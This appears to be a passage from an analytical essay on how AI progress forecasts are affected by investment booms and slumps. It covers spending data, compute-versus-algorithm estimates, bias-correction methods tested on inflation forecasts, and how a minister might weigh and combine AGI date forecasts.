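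Cotra's figure now looks too high. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known training run as of July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. But Cotra expected the most expensive run to produce an unreleased model, so an unknown run might have reached $1 billion.

A forecast from a boom year was too high and one from a slump was too low, which fits the common belief. But this isn't good evidence for it, because the forecasters and their methods differed too much. Cotra started from what a company might pay for a transformative model, while the superforecasters mostly extrapolated from recent prices.

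Errors in spending forecasts can move a predicted date by decades. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The largest cause was that the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years after 2024.

Cotra's own date seems too late mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual improvement was about 200 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Her estimate relied mostly on one study of image recognition, and she had said she spent less time on it than on any other major part of the model. She was fairly close on spending and the price of computing. In 2025 John Crox updated the figures for computing power and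 algorithms in Tom Davidson's later version of the model, and its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

### Capital spending and data centres

Financial analysts have underestimated the capital spending of the largest cloud companies three years in a row. This spending covers data centres, chips and other lasting assets. The table compares the growth they expected around the start of each year with growth calculated from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

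| Year | Expected growth | Actual growth | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 20% | 56% | −36 points |
| 2025 | About 20% | 73% | −53 points |
| 2026 | About 30% | About 87% | −57 points |

The expectations for 2024 and 2025 come from Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), and those for 2026 come from Otto's *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (2026). They cover slightly different groups of companies, but that can't explain errors this large. Vanguard lists $777 billion as actual spending for 2026, though part of it must be an estimate because the year isn't over.

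Analysts kept raising their forecasts for investment in 2026. In August 2025 they expected the four biggest spenders to invest $402 billion, only 15 per cent more than in 2025, according to Morningstar. By April 2026 they expected 64 per cent growth for a similar group, by Otto's figures, but even that forecast was too low.

The analysts seem to have expected the boom to fade. In late 2025, when spending was 75 per cent higher than a year earlier, they thought growth would slow to 25 per cent by the end of 2026. Anyone who used their figures to predict AI progress would have underestimated the available computing power, just as AI Digest's respondents underestimated the revenue that helps AI companies pay for it.

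Forecasts over a few months can be much better. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected first-quarter capital spending of $155.1 billion, and the result was $156.1 billion (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Half of the quarter had probably passed by the time of the projection, and companies order equipment well in advance.

Nobody can yet score the main forecast of data-centre capacity. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how much power the world's hyperscale data centres, those of at least 100 megawatts, could draw by the end of 2030. The total in 2024 was 36 gigawatts. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts, superforecasters 86 and the public 83, while the International Energy Agency projected between 62 and 108.

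The experts' figure of 92 gigawatts implies growth of about 17 per cent a year. It may well be too low, because capital spending more than tripled between 2024 and 2026. But turning money into capacity takes time. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that the head of Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, names power, permits and skilled labour as limits.

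### How much progress money buys

The computing power used to train notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year. Most attempts to measure its contribution estimate how much progress comes from more computing power and attribute the rest to better algorithms.

One such estimate covers language models over roughly the decade to 2023. Computing power grew ten-million-fold, and better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts equally, computing power contributed about 62 per cent and algorithms 38 per cent. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) finds a similar split in how much time people saved on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks as they used successive models. Computing power accounted for 56 per cent of the saving and algorithms for 44 per cent.

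*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on one possible reading of these percentages, that nearly half of progress would continue without more money. It compares small models trained with and without the main inventions of the period, and estimates that all the inventions together improved efficiency less than a hundredfold at that scale, not 22,000-fold.

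They think most of the missing gain comes from inventions that help more as models grow. The most important was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

If they are right, a forecaster who underestimates spending will usually underestimate algorithms too, because extra computing power makes the same inventions more valuable. This could explain part of Cotra's error about algorithms. But the largest model in their experiments had only 29 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, so they extrapolated a long way to the scale of leading systems.

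*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the argument, in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by computing power, so AI would eventually stop improving if developers stopped adding more. The paper also gives a reason to doubt this. Growing budgets may have led researchers to invent methods that suit large models, and in a slump they might look for methods that work well on small ones.

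### How long a slowdown would delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of the effects of slower spending. It uses METR's time horizons for software tasks. The horizon at a 50 per cent success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

They start from two assumptions. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more computing power for experiments, although good ideas may become harder to find. With steady growth, algorithmic efficiency then grows in proportion to computing power, and so does the time horizon:

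growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of computing power

The constant *c* comes from past data. If the growth rate of computing power halves, time horizons double every 14 months instead of every seven. A 64-fold increase (six doublings) then takes seven years instead of three and a half.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

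The formula is easy to use but has little evidence behind it. Computing power and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so that period provides no evidence of what happens when one of them slows. As a partial check, which they don't consider decisive, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. More computing power lengthened time horizons at a similar rate in both, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers also assume that computing power is what limits research. If AI systems could speed up their own development without extra chips, a funding slowdown would cause a much shorter delay.

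The spending projection may also be wrong, since most forecasts of AI spending have been too low. OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Growth in computing power could slow even if money stays plentiful. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Developers were on course to reach that limit around 2027. They could use more chips at once instead, but that would cost more.

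### Cheap computers in the earlier winters

Hans Moravec believed the earlier winters show that less money means slower progress. In a passage on "the big freeze" in *ROBOT* (1998), he argues that AI programs gained almost no computing power between 1960 and 1990, although computers improved enormously. A typical program had about one million instructions per second the whole time because, he says, funding fell and researchers bought more machines but cheaper ones. Chess was the main visible exception, because its prestige attracted large computer companies and talented programmers.

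This is some evidence that investment matters, since chess programs ran on more powerful machines and eventually beat the world champion. But Moravec's freeze lasted thirty years and included two booms, so a funding winter can't have caused all of it. Total US federal funding for computer science also rose over those decades, so his account of falling budgets may describe robotics laboratories like his own better than the whole field.

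The 1990s fit the claim even less well. Most accounts place at least the early part of the decade in the second winter, yet the computing power of AI programs doubled every year and reached several hundred million instructions per second by 1998. Researchers were using personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars, and cheaper hardware more than made up for tight budgets. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) links the extra power to machines that could read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

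Cheaper hardware would help much less now, because developers have been increasing computing power mainly by spending more. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. At that rate, if annual spending stopped growing, computing power would double every two and a half years. Whitfill and colleagues found that computing power had grown at nearly the same rate as time horizons, so by their formula time horizons would also take about two and a half years to double, instead of seven months. If their formula is roughly right, a funding winter now would slow AI progress much more than the one in the 1990s did.

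### The share-price fall of 2026

An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Whether this was the start of a slump depends on which measure is used, share prices, spending or mood.

Spending on computing is the right measure for the claim that money causes progress. Developers train models on chips they have bought or rented, and they still have those chips when share prices fall. By this measure there was no slump in the autumn. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that its third-quarter revenue had risen by 168 per cent in a year and that it was "largely sold out through 2027", according to Thoelcke. The prices of its older chips had risen by 30 to 50 per cent in one quarter. Oracle had $664 billion of contracted work still to deliver,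 although its shares had fallen by about a third since January.

These companies benefit from reporting high demand, but customers rarely pay more for old chips when spare chips are plentiful. Lower share prices could still reduce spending later by making it harder to raise money. CoreWeave, for example, was making a loss and planned to borrow at least another $4 billion. The effect on AI would take longer still, because models released over the following months would use equipment that companies had already bought.

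During the 2022–2023 dip, total corporate investment in AI fell sharply, but the large cloud companies' capital spending rose in 2022 and then fell by only 3 per cent, from $159 billion to $154 billion. The dip therefore provides little evidence about what happens to AI progress when spending on computing collapses.

Some people have lowered their spending forecasts since the fall. On 11 November Stephanie Link, of the investment firm Hightower, said data-centre spending by 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion, rather than the $7 trillion she had projected. Her new range is close to the $3.4 trillion that analysts already expected the large cloud companies to spend from 2027 to 2029, according to Vanguard's figures.

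Forecasts from before the fall already disagreed widely. Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* reports that in July the bank UBS expected growth in capital spending to slow to 25 per cent in 2027 and 6 per cent in 2028. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that in October the research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 growth from 50 to 60 per cent. The two forecasts may cover different companies, but at least one is probably far off.

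It is too early to tell whether the fall has changed forecasts of AI itself. AI Digest's survey for 2026 and the expert panel's tenth survey both closed before the fall began. The panel's later surveys will be more useful, because they can be compared with answers that many of the same people gave before the fall.

### Forecasts that attract money

Forecasts can also influence how much people invest in AI. In Davidson's 2023 model, as Astral Codex Ten explains, exciting demonstrations persuade investors that AI matters, their money pays for larger training runs, and those runs speed up progress. A persuasive forecast could start the same process.

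Let *θ* be the progress that would happen if a forecast attracted no money, *f* the forecast, and *k* the extra progress that each forecast point attracts. Then:

outcome = *θ* + *k* × *f*

Suppose *θ* is 40 points and *k* is 0.2. A forecaster who ignores her own influence predicts 40, and the outcome is 48, so she undershoots by 8. If she predicts 50, the outcome is also 50. A founder who predicts 80 attracts more money and gets 56. He still overshoots by 24 points, but without the extra money he would have overshot by 40.

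Economists have studied such forecasts for decades. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern speculated that people's reactions to public forecasts would always make them wrong. According to *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026), two papers showed in 1954 that a forecast can allow for people's reactions and still come true. Herbert Simon wrote one of them, three years before his forecast about chess.

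Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that when a forecaster isn't sure how people will react, even her most accurate forecast can be biased. They study central banks, which push inflation back towards a target. Investors instead tend to push AI progress in the direction of an optimistic forecast, but the same reasoning applies. In the example above, suppose *k* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is about 47, while the average outcome is about 49. An influential forecaster who wants the best score should therefore forecast slightly less progress than she expects.

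The investment that forecasts attract can't explain much of their record. One anonymous answer among hundreds in a survey attracts almost no money, yet survey respondents have often underestimated progress. Executives have far more influence, but their promises with deadlines have more often been too optimistic. Success also attracts investment, so the recent rise in both investment and AI progress doesn't show how much one caused the other.

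A forecast can attract plenty of money and still fail. The optimists of the 1960s had generous military funding but missed by decades, and Musk has missed his robotaxi dates even though investors have valued Tesla highly for the technology. Pessimistic forecasts can influence events too. The cuts that followed Lighthill's report made progress in Britain less likely. But American laboratories kept working and didn't build a highly general system before 2000 either, so the British cuts probably don't explain why Lighthill was right.

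## How to weight a forecast made in a boom or a slump

In the spring of 2026, when companies were spending more on AI than ever, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 as its median date for artificial general intelligence. A minister using that date to plan a retraining programme has to decide whether to adjust it because the forecast was made during a boom.

A reader could move every boom forecast later, or correct it by the average error of forecasts from earlier booms. She could also ignore the boom and correct for who made the forecast and what kind of question it answers. Or she could keep the predicted date and assume that the stated range is too narrow.

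Moving every boom forecast later is the simplest policy, but it has the least evidence to support it. It would have made the promises of the early boom and most robotaxi dates more accurate, but it would have made less accurate the benchmark forecasts of 2021, the mathematics forecasts of 2024 and, by Levermore's test, the 2016 survey.

### How much of a past error to correct

Anyone who corrects by an average past error has to decide how far to trust that average. It combines a lasting bias, which will probably return in the next boom, with accidents such as the sudden improvement of language models, which may not. Statisticians therefore correct by only a fraction of the average, a method they call shrinkage:

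correction = *w* × average past error

*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

Here τ is the typical size of a lasting bias, in years, as the minister judges it before she looks at the record. σ is the typical distance between one phase's average error and the lasting bias, and *n* is the number of past phases. As *n* rises, accidents affect the average less, so σ²/*n* falls and *w* moves towards 1.

Suppose τ is 5 years, σ is 10 years and there have been two past booms. Then *w* = 25 / (25 + 100/2), which is one third. If forecasts in those booms were 6 years too early on average, the correction is to add 2 years to a new boom forecast. The table shows how the correction grows with the number of booms.

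| Past phases | *w* | Correction for an average overshoot of 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.2 years |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.0 years |
| 5 | 0.56 | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 0.83 | 5.0 years |

She must count phases, not forecasts, so a thousand survey answers from one boom still give an *n* of about 1.

If biases and accidents both follow bell curves, the two-year correction has about a 40 per cent chance of making boom forecasts less accurate on average. The size of the correction depends heavily on τ, the typical size of a lasting bias, which is a guess. If τ were 10 years, the same record would lead to a correction of 4 years.

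Past errors with mixed signs further weaken the case for a correction. Errors of +7 and +5 years average 6, as do errors of +16 and −4, so the formula gives the same correction for both pairs if σ stays at 10. But the second pair suggests that phases differ more than she assumed. If she estimates σ from that pair, it rises to about 14 years and the correction falls to 1.2 years. With errors of +10 and −10, the correction is zero because the average is zero.

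### Corrections tested on inflation forecasts

Central banks provide a better test of such corrections because they forecast several times a year and soon learn the outcome. The Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts lean towards its target. Seong and Lee tried to correct this with four methods based on past errors, using only errors the public would have known at the time. They tested each method at four forecast horizons, from the current half-year to three quarters ahead. The table shows at how many horizons each method reduced the typical error.

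| Correction | 2016–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of recent errors | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Fraction of the latest error | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Average past error in the same state (above or below target) | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Fraction of the latest error, varying by state | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Correcting a forecast by the average error in the same state is the closest equivalent to correcting AI forecasts by phase. In the calm years before the pandemic, this cut the typical error by up to 22 per cent. From 2020 it raised the error at every forecast horizon, by 27 to 38 per cent. The only corrections that helped in those years were two others, both for the current half-year.

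Seong and Lee conclude that the corrections generally improve accuracy, and they prefer the one based on the latest error because it was the most stable. Their conclusion is fair for the calm years, but most of the corrections failed once conditions changed. Averages of past errors adjust slowly when a bias changes sign, and splitting the record by state leaves little data in each part. Before the pandemic, the correction that varied the latest error by state more than doubled the typical error of forecasts made three quarters ahead, partly because the bank's early forecasts had too many gaps.

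The evidence from other institutions is mixed. According to Seong and Lee, Arai (2014) improved the US Federal Reserve staff's forecasts with a correction that also used the staff's revisions. The European Central Bank has a bias like the Bank of Korea's. *The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections* (Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita, 2025) found that the ECB forecasts too little inflation when current inflation is above about 1.8 per cent. But the Korean results show that a real bias can be hard to correct.

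Forecasters can also use past errors to find a faulty assumption. Kanngiesser and Willems (2024), in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, found that the bank's policy committee had tended to underestimate how much rising real wages push up inflation. A forecaster who learns this can change the assumption without having to guess whether the next period will resemble the last.

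Todd did something similar with his own AI forecasts. In early 2025 he placed many of them halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also overlooked that, on a logarithmic trend, a benchmark score takes about as long to rise from 2 to 4 per cent as from 10 to 20. He fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

### Correcting by source and kind of question

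Todd's review of the 18 months to October 2026 also suggests adjusting a forecast according to who made it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks a good rule would have been to assume that whatever leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

Todd's rule of tripling the forecast time works for some older promises and fails for others. In March 2025 Dario Amodei gave six months for AI to write 90 per cent of code. Tripling that leads to September 2026, by which time AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. But tripling the three years that Elon Musk gave in 2015 for a fully autonomous Tesla leads to 2024 at the latest, and Tesla missed that date too. Todd fitted his rule to AI companies in a single boom, so it may not apply to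 cars or to a slump.

A single source can forecast too much progress on one kind of question and too little on another. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario forecast a best score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 per cent. Revenue, however, grew faster than forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, by Todd's figures, while the scenario had $38 billion for the largest company. Slowing the whole scenario down would have made its revenue forecasts less accurate.

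The correction also went out of date quickly. At 65 per cent of the original pace, full automation of coding would come in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (1.3 to three times was plausible). In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had forecast for five months later. On this measure the original forecast was too slow, and applying February's correction in November would have slowed it further.

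A good record on technical questions may not carry over to social ones. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay's technical forecasts held up, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. So the minister shouldn't assume that someone who foresaw chatbots and AI agents can foresee how employers will respond to them.

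### One forecast under four policies

The panel's date of 2050 is for a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of such a system by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, assuming it arrives this century.

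In 2026, 2050 is 24 years away. A minister who discounts every boom forecast might multiply that by 1.5, which gives 2062.

If she corrects by past booms, she has very few errors to use, because human-level AI has not arrived. If she treats Marvin Minsky's 1967 forecast as 25 years too early and keeps the same τ and σ, the correction is 5 years and the date becomes 2055. But the 2024 survey's mathematics forecast, from the present boom, was about 28 years too late. The two errors average −1.5 years, so using both moves her uncorrected date half a year earlier. Two errors so far apart also suggest that σ is much larger than 10 years. If she estimates σ from them, the correction shrinks to less than three weeks.

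To correct by source and kind of question, she has to decide which past questions are similar. If she counts the 28-year miss on mathematics as one past case, the date moves to 2044. The five milestones that ChatGPT met in 2022 give a smaller correction, since researchers had placed them four to ten years away. A typical error of −7 years moves the date only to about 2049.

Even if she makes no correction, she might widen the range, because Dillon found the Metaculus crowd far too confident in its numerical forecasts. Widening the panel's middle half by 50 per cent changes it from 2039–2065 to about 2033–2073.

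| Policy | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| Panel's forecast as stated | 2050 |
| Discount every boom forecast | 2062 |
| Correct by phase, early boom only | 2055 |
| Correct by phase, early and present booms | About 2050 |
| Correct by source and kind of question | 2044 to 2049 |
| No correction, wider range | 2050, with a middle half of about 2033 to 2073 |

Every policy starts from the same forecast, but the resulting dates span 18 years. Widening the range is the easiest policy to defend. A small shift to an earlier date is also reasonable, because experts have recently been too cautious about what AI can do. But the panel's definition also covers price and commercial availability, which may lag behind capability, so a shift of more than a few years would rely too much on mathematics.

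The choice of source affects a forecast more than any of these corrections. In November Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Their milestone is close to the panel's, but their forecast is about two decades earlier.

### Combining forecasts

The minister could combine the two forecasts, but she should average their probabilities rather than their dates. The midpoint between 2028 and 2050 is 2039, which hides the possibility that matters most to her, that such a system arrives before 2028. If she gives Lifland and colleagues a quarter of the weight and takes 50 per cent as their estimate, the combined probability of that is at least 12 per cent. From the panel's date alone, she would have treated it as remote.

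Combining forecasts works best when their errors differ. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts halves the variance of the error if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 5 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how easily people can mistake shared assumptions for independent agreement. In August, Lifland and colleagues used three methods to estimate when AI could replace a leading company's programmers, based on task lengths, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. But the methods shared much of one model and relied on guesses by the same people. Three months later, METR's figures implied a speed-up that even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance.

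Adding more sources can also make a forecast worse. In a Metaculus contest between AI systems and professional forecasters, a team of the ten best systems practically tied with the professionals, scoring 0.26 points per question below them. A team of all 274 systems scored 12.08 points below the professionals (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

### Trends and conditions

Before correcting an expert's forecast, a reader should compare it with a simple extension of the trend. Such extensions beat most individual participants in the 2022 tournament. The panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The record at that success rate had reached 3.1 hours by May 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it will pass eight hours in early 2027, so an expert who says 2030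 needs a reason to expect a slowdown.

Extrapolating a trend still requires judgement, because someone has to choose which trend to extend. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several measures of AI's contribution to research to estimate when AI could replace a company's human researchers. Their estimates ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. All of them rely on recent data, so each could be too early if spending on computing slumps.

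A forecaster can deal with that risk by giving separate probabilities for what happens if investment keeps growing and if it collapses. Suppose the forecaster gives a milestone a 50 per cent chance by 2033 if investment keeps growing and 20 per cent if it collapses. With a 30 per cent chance of collapse, the overall probability is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41 per cent. If share prices fall and the minister now thinks a collapse has a 60 per cent chance, she can work out the new figure, 32 per cent, without guessing how much the forecaster had already allowed for a collapse.

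Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because they show how a decision or an event would change the outcome. Such questions also reveal hidden differences in what people are forecasting. Until August, some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, while their published notes implied the opposite. The main drawback is that only the forecast for the condition that occurs can be scored. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasting systems, which now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

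Future corrections would involve less guesswork if organisers recorded each forecast's signed error, its source, the kind of question and whether investment was rising or falling when the forecaster answered. Two phases, four kinds of source and three kinds of question make 24 groups, so a tournament with 69 graded questions would average fewer than three per group. The same shrinkage formula could keep one unusual result in such a small group from producing a large correction.

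### When being late costs more than being early

The minister may have good reason to prepare for an earlier date even if she accepts the panel's forecast without adjusting it. If her programme starts too early, she pays teachers for courses that few people need yet, but if it starts too late, people lose their jobs before there is anywhere to retrain.

Let *a* be the cost of each year that she is ready too early and *b* the cost of each year that she is too late. Her expected cost is lowest if she plans for the date at which:

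chance that AI has already arrived = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If being late is three times as bad as being early, she should be ready by the date when there is a one-in-four chance that AI has arrived. On the panel's figures that is 2039, 11 years before the median. If being early is three times as bad, she should plan for 2065, even though her estimate of when AI will arrive is the same. Both dates would be somewhat later if they included the one-in-five chance the median expert gives to no such system arriving this century.

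A reader should keep the probability of an outcome separate from the harm a wrong forecast would do, because some forecasters have already combined the two. Seong and Lee cite a 2008 study by Capistrán, which inferred from the Federal Reserve's forecasts that the Fed considers underestimating inflation worse than overestimating it. If an official has already adjusted a forecast to be safe, a reader who adds her own safety margin allows for the same harm twice.

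Unequal losses can also become an excuse for almost any spending. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can defend every further precaution by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe. They also note that the losses from acting too early, such as research that nobody pursues, are easy to overlook because they are spread out and hard to measure. The minister therefore needs evidence for the ratio of *b* to *a* as well as for the date.

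She can avoid some of the problem by splitting the programme into stages. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments build expertise and ways of tracking AI whatever date they expect, and expand help for workers when they observe effects such as lost jobs. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or GDP, which is a reason to delay the most expensive courses. But hiring teachers takes time, so she could design the courses and test them on a small scale now, and decide in advance how large a fall in office jobs would make her expand them.
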